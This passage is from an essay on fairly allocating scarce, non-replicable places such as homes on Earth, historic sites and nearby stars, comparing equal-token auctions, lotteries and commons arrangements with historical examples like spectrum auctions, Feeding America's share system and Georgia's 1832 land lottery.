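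In Condorelli's example, a flu vaccine does the most good for people who meet many others at work. They may well be poorer than average, so giving it away could do more good than selling it. If claims get stronger as bids rise but weaker among the very highest bids, the official should cap the bids and hold a lottery among people who reach the cap. This might suit homes on Earth if they had to be sold for money, because high bids would come partly from people who loved a place, but the highest would come mostly from people with vast fortunes.

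*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) studies a market with buyers and sellers. If one side is poorer on average, the best policy is to tax trades and pay the proceeds to that side. Price controls, with the rationing they cause, can be best when people on the same side differ a lot in how badly they need money and their behaviour in the market is a good sign of who needs it most. Northwestern University's *When inequality is significant, free markets are not necessarily the way to go* (2020) gives the example of people who kept driving for ride-hailing companies early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Many of them probably needed the money badly, which is a reason to pay them more than the market would. This reason would mostly disappear once everyone was rich, because a family would then sell its valley cheaply only if it didn't care much about the valley.

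*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) studies the case most like handing out places on Earth, in which a public body has goods of varying quality to distribute. Giving away the lower-quality ones can be best if everyone wants the good and the body can't pay money directly to the group it hopes to help. If it can pay them, giving the good to everyone for free is never best. Markets do well when people's bids reflect their tastes more than their wealth, and equal tokens are meant to bring this about.

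Governments could also tax the rich and then sell places for ordinary money. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) finds that an income tax is enough, and markets for goods should be left alone, under three conditions. People's tastes must not affect how much an extra dollar is worth to them or how much the government cares about helping them, and must be unrelated to their ability to earn. The first condition would probably fail for Earth, because an extra million dollars would mean little to someone content in orbit and a lot to someone saving for a house by the sea.

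Taxing fortunes until everyone could bid equally would also take far more from the rich than tokens would. The economist James Tobin argued in 1970 that societies can tolerate inequality in most things while insisting on equality in a few, such as food in wartime. Tokens would apply this idea to Earth, so even someone who owned a thousand galaxies would have no advantage in bidding for a cottage.

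### Selling the airwaves

The United States has tried three ways of handing out licences to use radio frequencies. For decades the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held hearings, where applicants argued over who would serve the public best. The hearings were slow, and the FCC often struggled to find a good reason to prefer one company's plans to another's. In the 1980s the FCC turned to lotteries for mobile phone licences and received nearly 400,000 applications, many from people with no intention of running a phone network. A group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a phone company for $41 million.

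Congress authorised auctions in 1993. The first, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten paging licences, and another, which ended the following March, raised about $7 billion. The public got money that would otherwise have gone to lucky applicants. In 2016 and 2017 the FCC bought frequencies back from television stations and sold them to mobile companies. The sale raised $19 billion before costs, according to Milgrom and Console Battilana (2021), whose company advised on the design.

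In 1996 the FCC tried to help smaller bidders by reserving some licences for small companies and letting them pay over ten years. Several bid more than they could afford, including NextWave, which promised $4.7 billion and went bankrupt two years later. Litigation over its licences lasted until 2003, while much of the spectrum lay unused.

Auctioning radio licences for ordinary money works fairly well because the bidders are companies, and a company that can make good use of a frequency can usually borrow to pay for it. A family that loves a valley can't borrow against the pleasure of living there, so these auctions are poor evidence that selling homes on Earth for money would be fair.

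### Selling food for fake money

The charity Feeding America has used tokens since 2005 to divide donated food among more than 200 regional food banks. Before that, food banks waited in a queue, and the one at the front was offered the next load. Feeding America didn't know what each food bank already had, so it offered potatoes to Idaho's food bank, which had a warehouse full of them (Prendergast 2017, *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*).

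Food banks now bid for about 50 truckloads a day with a currency called shares, which they can't exchange for real money. Their budgets depend on how many poor people live in their area, so a food bank with rich donors has no advantage. Each night, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day, again according to need. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly, and food banks can receive shares for taking unwanted loads. The designers considered the second-price rule but decided that "you pay what you bid" was easier to understand.

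The bids revealed how much food banks wanted each kind of food, which nobody had known. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce. A quarter of food banks chose to take less than half the weight of food they had taken before, and another quarter took at least twice as much. Food banks that mainly bought cheaper foods got 66% more of those foods than under the queue, and 10% more of the expensive ones, partly because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent. Feeding America set up a committee to hear complaints of unfairness, but no food bank had brought one by the time Prendergast was writing.

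Some bidders still lose, because tokens can't create more baby formula or more Aegean coast. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) reports that a Missouri food bank won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares but was outbid on a load of baby formula that went for 40,000, more than the food bank had.

Prendergast thinks the system worked for two unusual reasons. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that is outbid today can bid again tomorrow. And food banks expect to keep bidding indefinitely, so they don't mind saving their shares. Neither would be true if governments sold Earth outright, because the best places would be sold only once and the losing bidders would have nothing to save their shares for.

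### What the tokens could buy

Tokens are worth saving only if there is something else to spend them on. If they could buy only one particular home, everyone who wanted it at all would bid all their tokens. The auction would end in a tie, and the bidders would have to draw lots.

A better plan is to let people use the same tokens to buy every kind of good that can't be replicated, including homes on Earth, time in old cities and early places on ships to nearby stars. Because the tokens can't be used for anything else, they also avoid the problem with giving people galaxies as compensation.

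How well an auction works depends on how much people's wants differ. Suppose 1,000 people each get 100 tokens a year, and there are 100 homes on Earth. If they all want only Earth, they will spend all 100,000 tokens on it. A year in a home will cost 1,000 tokens, so each person can afford about five weeks a year. Taking turns would give the same result. If half of them would rather save for a starship, the price of a year on Earth falls to 500 tokens and the others get about ten weeks each.

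Some evidence suggests that people do want different things. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 42% of Americans said they would be interested in orbiting Earth in a spacecraft and 58% said they would not. In a Gallup survey covering 2021, only 16% of adults worldwide said they would like to move permanently to another country. Many of them would be moving for money or safety, which transformative AI might provide at home. So most people may want to live near where they live now, and competition for any one valley could be milder than competition for Earth as a whole. This doesn't apply to famous places such as Venice, which people from every country want to see.

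Even when people want different things, equal budgets make ties common. If two people with 100 tokens each want the same home most, no price will let only one of them afford it. The economist Eric Budish showed in 2011 that for problems like this, giving people very slightly different budgets, chosen at random, allows prices at which demand nearly matches supply. The Wharton business school uses a version of the method to assign courses. With homes, though, the method would in effect be a lottery, because a budget of 101 tokens instead of 100 could decide who lives in a valley for the next 50 years.

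Tokens would fail if people could sell them. If Greta could pay Farid for his tokens, or pay him to bid for the home and let her live there, her $20 million would again help her get it. A rule that the winner must live in the home would stop the simplest schemes. Stopping present owners from selling privately for money would be harder. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) examines programmes whose users can always turn to a private market, an option that limits what a planner can achieve. If tokens bought only public land and the best coasts stayed privately owned, rich people would buy the coasts with money.

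### Selling for ever, or for a time

Leases would provide a steady supply of things to bid for with tokens. If ten million homes on Earth had 50-year leases with staggered end dates, 200,000 would become available each year. The tokens spent on them could be returned to everyone in equal amounts. Feeding America also returns spent shares each night, but according to need. People born after the first auction would get tokens too. An outright sale would leave them with nothing to bid for, especially if medicine had ended ageing and the first owners never died.

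Leases have their own problems. Tenants have little reason to plant an orchard near the end of a lease, and they may use their votes to improve their terms. In Canberra, where the government owned the land, residents originally paid an annual rent of 5% of the land's value, which officials reassessed every 20 years. The federal government abolished the rent in 1970, in effect giving most of the land's value to whoever held the leases.

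A land-value tax, the policy that Henry George made famous, produces a similar result without an end date. Since nobody can make more land, taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. It lowers the price instead. If a plot brings in rent R each year, the interest rate is r and the tax is a fraction t of the price, buyers will pay

P = R/(r + t)

If the plot earns $10,000 a year in rent and the interest rate is 4%, it sells for $250,000 without a tax. A 4% tax halves the price to $125,000 and raises $5,000 a year. A 16% tax cuts the price to $50,000 and raises $8,000 a year, so the public gets four fifths of the rent and the owner is more like a tenant. Whoever owns the land when the tax is introduced bears the whole loss, because later buyers pay less for it. A 2018 study of Danish land taxes found that prices changed by about as much as the formula implies.

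Somebody has to decide what the land is worth, which is difficult if nothing else is like it. In *Radical Markets* (2018), the lawyer Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl propose that owners set the value themselves. Each owner names a price, pays tax on it every year, and must sell to anyone who offers that much. Naming a higher price increases the owner's tax but reduces the risk of losing the property.

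Suppose Hana's home is worth 100 tokens to her. Each year there is a 20% chance that someone takes an interest in it, and that person is equally likely to value it at anything from 0 to 200 tokens. Hana names the price that leaves her best off on average.

| Annual tax | Price Hana names | Tax she pays | Chance of a sale each year | Chance she is still there after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
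| None | 150 | 0 | 5% | 36% |
| 5% | 125 | 6.25 | 7.5% | 21% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 12% |

Without the tax, Hana holds out for 150 and turns away people who value the home at 120, which is more than it is worth to her. With a 10% tax, she names its true value to her, and anyone who values it more can buy it. Posner and Weyl suggest taxing most property at around 7% and returning much of the revenue to the public in equal payments.

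The obvious objection is that no home is secure. At a 10% tax, Hana will probably have to leave within seven years. She could make sure of staying by pricing her home at 200 tokens, but then she would pay 20 tokens a year instead of 10. Posner and Weyl can reply that nobody has to sell for less than the price they chose, and that people who are strongly attached to their homes can protect themselves by setting high prices. But Hana would pay extra for security that most owners now take for granted. If bidders used money, anyone rich enough to buy up the street could also force her to sell.

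Equal tokens would remove that last danger, but people who move would still lose more than a home. Hana's neighbours lose a friend when she goes, and no price she names includes their loss. If Stilz is right that residents have a right to stay in places where they have built their lives, nobody should be able to force Hana out by paying the price she named. The tax makes more sense for property that nobody lives in, such as empty estates and hotels, because a forced sale wouldn't disrupt anyone's life. Residents could lease their homes for as long as they want to stay, perhaps paying rent in tokens.

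### Places that should have no price

Some people think certain places should not be for sale. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel distinguishes two objections to markets. The first is that they are unfair when some people are much poorer than others, and the second is that putting a price on some goods degrades them. One of his examples is Yosemite National Park, where touts resold $20 campsites for $100 or more. Giving everyone equal tokens to bid with would largely meet the first objection, but the second would remain because bidding would still put a price on these places.

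Economists tend to reply that the first objection calls for better markets. In an early draft of *Redistribution through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) accept that prices can exploit people when inequality is large, but argue for designing the market with inequality in mind rather than banning it. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply that the meaning of a price is a matter of custom. Many churches and temples charge visitors for entry and are still considered holy, and the Sioux hold Pe' Sla just as sacred after paying to get it back.

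But prices can change how people behave. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. When six of them introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, late collections roughly doubled, and they didn't fall again after the fine ended. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a fee for a service. Visitors who had spent a year's tokens on an hour at a shrine might likewise feel entitled to take photographs during prayers.

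Another reason to keep some places out of the auction is that, even with equal budgets, a small group with a strong claim can be outbid by a large group with a mild wish. The Anangu, the traditional owners of Uluru in central Australia, had long asked tourists not to climb the rock, and the national park closed the climb in 2019. If everyone in the world could bid for the right to climb, a few thousand Anangu would have to outbid millions of tourists each year to keep people off. An auction is a reasonable way to choose between people who want a place for similar purposes, such as two families who want the same house, but a poor way to decide whether a sacred site should be open to tourists.

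If sacred places are exempt, people will have a reason to call their neighbourhood sacred whenever the bidding gets expensive. Officials could ask whether a community worshipped or buried its dead there before anyone proposed an auction. That test would protect Uluru and most old temples, and would make it hard for places like golf clubs to qualify.

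## Would a lottery be fair?

When two people with equal tokens want the same home above everything else, their bids tie, and the usual solution is to draw lots. Governments could also skip the auction and give away every scarce place by lottery. That would give rich and poor people the same chance, but most entrants would get nothing, and the winner of a home might want it less than many of the losers do.

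### Why an equal chance might matter

The philosopher John Broome gave the best-known argument for lotteries in "Fairness" (1990). He distinguishes claims, which are duties owed to the person who would get the good, from other reasons for giving it to them. If Ivan is ill, he may have a claim to a medicine. If he would also finish a symphony once he recovered, that is another reason to treat him, but it doesn't give him a claim. Broome thinks fairness is only about claims, and requires that they be satisfied in proportion to their strength.

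Fairness in this sense depends only on how people do compared with each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes a passage in which Broome accepts that fairness is "perfectly achieved" when all the candidates get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. So if Ivan and Jia have equal claims to one home, leaving it empty would be perfectly fair, though very wasteful. Giving it to Ivan would satisfy his claim completely and hers not at all. A coin toss avoids the waste and gives each of them an equal chance, which Broome regards as a substitute for an equal share. It is less fair than dividing the home, but fairer than simply choosing Ivan.

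The economist Peter Diamond defended equal chances in 1967, in reply to John Harsanyi, who thought societies should maximise people's average expected satisfaction. Suppose the home is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to Ivan produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives Ivan and Jia an expected 1/2 each, which also totals 1, so the two options are equally good on Harsanyi's theory. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better, because it gives Jia "a fair shake".

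If the coin lands in Ivan's favour, Jia can argue that tossing it again would be better than handing him the home, and she can repeat this argument each time she loses. The economist Mark Machina answered such arguments in 1989 with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. When the loser asks for a second toss, she refuses because he has already had his chance. Her refusal seems right, but it means that fairness depends on what happened earlier as well as on what people can still get.

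### Keeping bad reasons out

A lottery may be worth holding even if a losing ticket is worth nothing. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, the political theorist Peter Stone examines the claims that people should draw lots when they have no reason to prefer one option, when they want to be fair, and when they want to stop others from trying to influence the result. Stone finds that all three rely on what he calls a *sanitizing effect*, which means that a draw keeps bad reasons out of a decision by keeping out all reasons. An official choosing who gets a valley might favour a cousin or take a bribe, and a well-run draw prevents both.

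A lottery also ignores good reasons for choosing one person over another. According to a review of Stone's *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his rule is to use a lottery when keeping out bad reasons matters more than losing good ones. A lottery for ten similar houses by the sea would ignore hardly any good reasons. But if the crew of the first starship were drawn from all of humanity, most of them couldn't do the job.

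Officials can first consider good reasons for choosing some people over others, by setting a test and then drawing lots among everyone who passes. But each test gives officials back some of the discretion that the lottery was meant to remove. A test of whether applicants "truly love" a valley would be easy to abuse, unlike a test of whether they can repair a life-support system.

### One chance in 25 million

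If everyone alive entered a draw for the 336 star systems within 33 light-years, each person's chance of winning one would be about one in 25 million. Suppose owning a system would add 5 points to someone's satisfaction, on a scale where 100 is the most that ordinary galaxies could give. A ticket would then add 0.0000002 points on average, which is a negligible benefit.

The losers might still get a reason to accept the result. In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2022) argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough for this. It must also be true that the loser could easily have won, which can be so even if winning was improbable. If the drum had turned slightly further, another slip would have come out, whether it held two slips or 8.3 billion. By contrast, suppose officials gave the stars to people with a particular DNA sequence. Even if nobody could have predicted the winners,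 it would be hard to tell the losers that they could easily have won.

Even if losers have a reason to accept the result, they still go without a star. For homes on Earth, governments can do better by offering smaller prizes more often. Suppose they drew lots for the 200,000 leases that came up each year in the earlier example of ten million homes. If all 8.3 billion people entered every draw, each would have only a 0.24% chance of winning at least once in a century. But if 99% of people were content with copies of Earth and stayed out, the other 83 million would each have a 21% chance in a century and a 91% chance in a thousand years. If medicine ended ageing, most people who cared about living on the original Earth would eventually get to.

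### Should residents get better odds?

Broome's principle implies that people with unequal claims should have unequal chances. In a *weighted lottery*, someone whose claim is twice as strong gets twice as many tickets. This seems a natural way to recognise the stronger claims of people who already live in a place or have deep ties to it.

A lottery weighted by strength of claim works tolerably well with two people, but any fixed weight would fail to protect people who live somewhere popular. If a resident's claim is nine times as strong as a single newcomer's, the resident has a 90% chance of staying. If 1,000 newcomers enter with one ticket each and the resident has ten, that chance falls to 10/1,010, or about 1%. The resident would need 9,000 tickets to keep it at 90%.

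Critics also object that nobody could calculate the right weights, and that the person with the weaker claim will sometimes win. Broome can reply to the second objection that a weaker claim is still a claim, and that always favouring the stronger one would give the other person nothing. This reply is persuasive when the claims are close, but much less so when one person would lose their home and the other would gain a holiday cottage.

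If residents have a right of occupancy, they shouldn't have to enter a draw to keep their homes. As Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, mention, officials can adapt a lottery to respect existing tenants. The economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez described one way to do this in 1999:

1. Officials draw an order, and people choose homes in that order.
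2. If someone asks for a home whose resident hasn't chosen yet, the resident moves to the front of the queue.
3. The resident can keep the home or ask for another. If the other home also has a resident who hasn't chosen, that person moves to the front in turn.
4. If the requests form a circle, everyone in it gets the home they asked for.

No resident ends up with a home they like less than their current one, and those who would rather move can, which frees their homes for others.

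This doesn't help exiles, who have ties to a place but no home there. Suppose 50 exiles and 10,000 other people enter a draw for 100 empty homes. If each exile has ten tickets, their chance of a home is about 9%. If officials instead reserve 25 homes for a draw among the exiles, their chance is 50%, however many other people apply. Reserving homes protects a small group better than giving it extra tickets does, though officials still have to decide how many homes to reserve.

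### Two ways to draw lots

Even when people have equal claims, some lotteries are better than others. The most common method is to draw a random order and let people choose in turn (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013). In *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) showed that this can give everyone worse chances of getting what they want than another lottery would.

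Suppose there is one home on Earth and one claim to the nearest star, and nobody may have both. Ivan and Jia prefer the home, Kofi and Lena prefer the star, and all four would be glad to get either. If they choose in an order drawn by lot, Ivan's chances are as follows.

- He is first with probability 1/4, and takes the home.
- He is second with probability 1/4. In two cases out of three, Kofi or Lena went first and took the star, so Ivan gets the home. In the other case Jia took the home, so he gets the star.
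- He is third or fourth with probability 1/2, and gets neither.

His chance of the home is 1/4 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 5/12, and his chance of the star is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Jia's chances are the same. Kofi and Lena each have a 1/12 chance of the home and a 5/12 chance of the star.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's alternative, the *probabilistic serial* rule, treats each prize as a cake made of chances. All four people eat at the same speed, starting with their favourite cake and moving on to their favourite of those left when it runs out. Ivan and Jia eat the home while Kofi and Lena eat the star. Both cakes run out together, once each person has eaten half of one. Officials then toss a coin between Ivan and Jia for the home, and another between Kofi and Lena for the star.

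| Rule | Chance of favourite | Chance of the other prize | Chance of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn order | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Probabilistic serial | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Everyone prefers the second rule, because it replaces each person's 1/12 chance of the prize they like less with an extra 1/12 chance of the one they like more. When the order is drawn by lot, Ivan and Jia sometimes come first and second, and whoever is second takes the star that Kofi and Lena both prefer. Kofi and Lena then have nothing to trade, so nobody can fix this afterwards. All four could have gained only by trading chances before the draw.

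A big advantage of the drawn order is that nobody can gain by lying, because you take what you like best when your turn comes. Under the eating rule, lying sometimes helps. Suppose Ivan values the home at 10 and the star at 9, Jia wants the home first and the star second, and Kofi wants only the star. If Ivan is honest, he gets a 1/2 chance of the home and a 1/6 chance of the star, worth 6.5. If he pretends to prefer the star, he gets a 1/2 chance of the star and a 1/4 chance of the home, worth 7. Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proved that, with at least four people and four goods, no rule can always avoid waste of this kind, prevent people from gaining by lying, and treat people with the same preferences equally.

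How much this matters depends on how many copies of each good there are. Che and Kojima proved that the two rules give nearly the same chances when there are very many copies of each, as with places at large schools. But non-replicable goods are often one of a kind. Manea (2009), in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*, showed that when there are many different goods and only one copy of each, there is almost always another lottery that some people would prefer to the drawn order and everyone else would like at least as much.

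That result doesn't show how much better the other lottery would be. Parag Pathak compared the two rules using the choices of about 8,000 students in New York's public schools. According to Manea, about 50% of the students would have had better chances under the eating rule and about 6% under the drawn order, but Che and Kojima describe the difference as small. For thousands of similar flats by the sea, a drawn order is probably good enough, and it is much easier to explain. The eating rule has a larger advantage when the prizes are as different as Venice and Alpha Centauri.

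### A market in chances

Both rules use only people's rankings, so they treat strong and weak preferences the same. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) contrasts them with rules under which people put a number on how much they value each good. The classic example is the market that Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proposed in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*. Everyone gets the same budget of tokens to spend on chances of getting goods. Organisers set prices so that the chances people buy of getting each good add up to one, then hold a lottery with those chances.

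Suppose Ivan, Jia and Kofi are dividing a home on Earth, a place on the first starship and a flat in an ordinary habitat. Each person ranks them in that order. Ivan and Jia value the home at 10, the starship place at 2 and the flat at 0. Kofi values them at 10, 8 and 0. Since their rankings are identical, both the drawn order and the eating rule give everyone a 1/3 chance of each.

In the market, each of them has 100 tokens. A guaranteed home costs 200, a guaranteed starship costs 100, and the flat is free. Kofi buys the starship outright. Ivan and Jia each buy a 50% chance of the home and take the flat if they lose.

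| | Expected value with equal chances | Expected value in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 4 | 5 |
| Jia | 4 | 5 |
| Kofi | 6 | 8 |

All three do better, and nobody envies anyone else's chances, because everyone could have bought the same ones. The method also solves the problem of ties in an equal-token auction. If a million people want one villa above all else, they can each buy a one-in-a-million chance of getting it.

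The main drawback is that people must say how much they want each thing, which is harder than ranking the things. In a small market, people could also gain by understating how much they want a good, which would lower its price. With millions of buyers, this would make little difference.

### When winners can sell

Lotteries can also beat an ordinary money auction when some people are too poor to bid. In *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (2013), Che, Gale and Kim found that giving goods out at random and letting winners resell them can benefit people more overall than a competitive market. They explain in *Efficient assignment mechanisms for liquidity-constrained agents* (2013) that people who badly want a good but have little cash may win and keep it, while winners who don't much want it can sell it to someone who does.

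Suppose 80 people want 40 homes. Half of them are keen and value a home at $1 million, while the others value one at $400,000. Half of each group is rich, and the rest can pay no more than $300,000. In a market, the 40 rich people outbid everyone else. In a lottery whose winners can sell, ten keen poor people win on average, and they turn down any offer below $1 million. Ten keen rich people also win on average, and the other ten buy homes from less keen winners for about $400,000 each.

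| | Homes in a market | Homes after a lottery with resale |
|---|---|---|
| Keen and rich | 20 | 20 |
| Keen and poor | 0 | 10 |
| Less keen | 20 | 10 |

However, resale attracts speculators. Che and Gale (2006) point out in *Market versus Non-Market Assignment of Initial Ownership* that the result depends on resale but that speculation undermines it. If 920 people who don't want to live in the homes join the draw, the keen poor people will win fewer than one home between them on average. Rich buyers will get nearly all the others, as in the market, but the money will go to speculators who won the draw. This is roughly what happened with American mobile phone licences in the 1980s. Che and colleagues' best scheme includes a cash payment that encourages people who don't much want the good to stay out of the draw.

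The argument for resale applies only if people would otherwise bid with unequal wealth, so it doesn't support resale after an equal-token auction.

### Rafting the Grand Canyon

The US National Park Service uses a weighted lottery to decide who can lead a private rafting trip through the Grand Canyon. It previously used a waiting list, which had a backlog of more than 30 years by 2006, according to *Grand Canyon Lottery*, a page by the river runners' group RRFW.

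Applicants now usually get between one and five chances, with more for those who haven't rafted the canyon or won a permit recently. According to the National Park Service's *Noncommercial River Trip Support Documents*, a computer makes one copy of an application for each chance, shuffles all the copies, and goes through them in order. Each applicant gets the highest-ranked date on their list that is still free.

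The February 2025 lottery drew 7,700 applications for 448 river-trip launches in 2026, according to the National Park Service's *Noncommercial River Lottery Statistics* (2025). That was about 17 per launch, up from nine in 2014. Demand varied widely by date, with 707 applications for the two launches on 2 October and eight for the one on 28 December. The table shows how often requests for standard-size trips succeeded.

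| Launch months | Requests with one chance | Requests with five chances |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | 0 of 1,110 | 62 of 3,938 (1.6%) |
| May–August | 3 of 1,096 (0.3%) | 81 of 6,688 (1.2%) |
| September–October | 4 of 2,231 (0.2%) | 53 of 8,049 (0.7%) |
| November–February | 17 of 1,271 (1.3%) | 73 of 1,452 (5.0%) |

These percentages understate an applicant's chance of a trip, because each application can list up to five dates. The limit also gives people a reason not to list the dates they most want. Someone who lists five dates in early October will probably get nothing, so they may do better to list a cold week in December that they don't really want.

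The weights spread trips more evenly over time by giving recent winners a lower chance than everyone else. The rules also make permits hard to trade. If the leader can't go and has no approved substitute, the Park Service cancels the trip and offers the date in a later draw, according to the National Park Service's *Weighted Lottery*. Money still helps, because people can pay a company for a guided trip instead of relying on luck. A similar lottery would suit short stays in popular places on Earth. It is less suitable for permanent homes, because a family that misses out can't simply try again next year.

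### Georgia's land lotteries

The largest experiment in giving away land by lot took place in the American state of Georgia. In 1795 its legislators sold almost 60% of what is now Alabama and Mississippi to four companies for $500,000, after the companies and their allies had used bribes to win the contract. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Land Lottery System*, this scandal led the state to adopt lotteries. Stone recommends using lotteries in response to corruption like this. Between 1805 and 1833 Georgia held eight lotteries and distributed about three quarters of the state to around 100,000 families and individuals, for an average of seven cents an acre.

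In *Shocking Behavior* (2015), Bleakley and Ferrie studied the main draw of 1832. Officials put about 85,000 slips with names into one drum. They put 18,309 slips for 160-acre plots into another, with enough blanks to make the numbers equal. They drew from both drums at once, so chance decided both who won and how good their land was. About 98% of eligible men entered. Winners paid an $18 fee and could sell the land immediately without seeing it.

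Bleakley and Ferrie traced some 14,000 eligible men in the 1850 census and found that winners were on average $748 richer than losers, about five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. But the winners' children were no more likely to go to school, their sons were no wealthier as adults, and their grandchildren were no more likely to be able to read. Errors in matching people by name could hide small differences, though the difference between the fathers was still visible.

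This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a land lottery would create a permanent upper class. But Georgia gave away ordinary farmland, and the losers' sons could buy similar land elsewhere. Families that won the only villas on a famous coast might keep their advantage for much longer, especially if the winners never die.

The draw treated the people who could enter about as fairly as a lottery can. But the land belonged to the Cherokee, who were still living on it and fighting in court to stay. In March 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there, and the state held the draw anyway. In 1838 soldiers forced out about 16,000 Cherokee, and historians commonly estimate that 4,000 died. Georgia had taken the land for most of the earlier lotteries from the Muscogee, or Creek.

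The lottery's rules reversed a right of occupancy, because living on the land disqualified a person from winning it. Georgia Archives' *1832 Land Lottery* lists extra draws for married men, war widows and disabled veterans, but men had to be US citizens to enter, and the state barred anyone who had taken up residence in Cherokee territory. Legislators were probably aiming that ban at white squatters. Georgia also could not claim that the land was going to waste, since Bleakley and Ferrie cite evidence that Cherokee farmers grew corn about as productively as their white neighbours.

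In Broome's terms, the people with the strongest claims had no tickets, so equal chances for everyone else couldn't make the result fair. Stone's sanitizing effect didn't help either, because bad reasons had already influenced the outcome before the draw. The lottery may also have made the injustice harder to undo, by giving thousands of voters a personal stake in the eviction. Some winners used their winnings to buy people, and by 1840 winners owned on average one more slave than losers did.

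A government that wanted to raffle homes on Earth would therefore have to settle the claims of residents and exiles before the draw. A raffle for Alpha Centauri would be simpler, because nobody would have to leave to make room for the winners. But the organisers could repeat Georgia's other mistake by giving tickets only to their own citizens.

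## Could Earth and its historic places be held in common?

Auctioning a valley or assigning it by lottery gives it to a few people and excludes everyone else. But people can share access to a place even when they can't share ownership. A 2003 Scottish law, for example, lets everyone walk and camp on most land, whoever owns it, if they behave responsibly and keep away from people's homes.

"Holding Earth in common" could mean any of three arrangements.

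- *Open access* means that anyone may use a place and there are no rules. Fishing on the high seas worked like this for most of history.
- A *commons* is a resource that a group uses under shared rules and that no one owns privately. Farmers in the Swiss village of Törbel have shared mountain pastures in this way for more than 500 years. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to graze more cows there in summer than they can feed through the winter.
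- A *reserve in trust* has a trustee who looks after it for other people, who may have no say in how it is run and may not have been born yet. Britain's National Trust, a conservation charity, holds much of its land on terms that prevent it from selling.

The political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom explained such differences by splitting ownership into five rights: to enter a place, to take things from it, to manage it, to keep others out, and to sell or lease any of these rights. Törbel's farmers jointly hold the first four. Visitors to a reserve usually have only the right to enter.

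### Why open access fails

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument against open access in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets all the profit from the cow, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the loss of the grass it eats. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker tested this reasoning with a laboratory game. Eight players each divided a stock of counters between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per counter, and a shared resource, which paid 23 − X/4 cents per counter, where X was the total number of counters in the resource. The group does best when X is 36. Each counter in the resource then earns 14 cents, 9 more than in the safe investment, so the group gains $3.24. But if each player tries only to maximize their own earnings, X rises to 64, each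 counter in the resource earns 7 cents, and the group's gain falls to $1.28.

With N selfish players, the share of the possible gain that survives is

4N/(N + 1)²

This is 40% for eight players, 0.4% for a thousand, and practically nothing for 8.3 billion.

Hardin thought national parks had the same problem, since they were open to everyone and there is only one Yosemite Valley. The options were to sell the parks, or to ration entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. Hardin found them all objectionable but thought people had to choose one or watch the parks deteriorate.

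Ostrom showed that people can share a resource without ruining it. In the laboratory, players who couldn't communicate did even worse than the theory predicts. When the researchers let them talk, they took less and earned more, even though nobody could enforce their promises. Schlager found that 33 of the 44 groups of coastal fishers she studied had their own rules about who could fish where and how. Shui Yan Tang found that 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems worked well, a better record than the government-run systems had in the same study.

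These cases refute the claim that users always destroy what they share, but they don't show how common success is, because researchers may prefer to write about villages that have found a clever solution. Hardin limited the claim to an "unmanaged commons" in a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Ostrom accepted that Hardin's prediction holds fairly well for strangers who can't talk to each other, which roughly describes most of Earth's 8.3 billion claimants.

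### Eight principles for eight billion people

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that made a commons last, but the rules varied too much among successful groups. Her team found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what they could do with it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she instead listed eight general features of long-lasting commons. A later review of about 100 studies found that roughly two thirds supported her list.

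| Principle | Would it work for Earth? |
|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends | Partly. Earth has an obvious edge, but people disagree about the headcount |
| 2. Rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more | Yes, if each place has its own rules |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | No |
| 4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Partly. Machines could watch cheaply, but distant claimants could hardly supervise them |
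| 5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences | Yes for visitors, but not for powerful states |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby | No, when the parties live on different continents or planets |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | Uncertain. States would have to give up some of their power |
| 8. Large systems have several layers, with small groups inside bigger ones | Yes |

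The third principle fails most clearly. If every living person spoke for one minute at a meeting about Earth, the meeting would last almost 16,000 years. A parliament with one member for every ten million people would have a manageable 830 members. But no voter would have much influence over it, and people who had never seen a valley would easily outvote those who live there.

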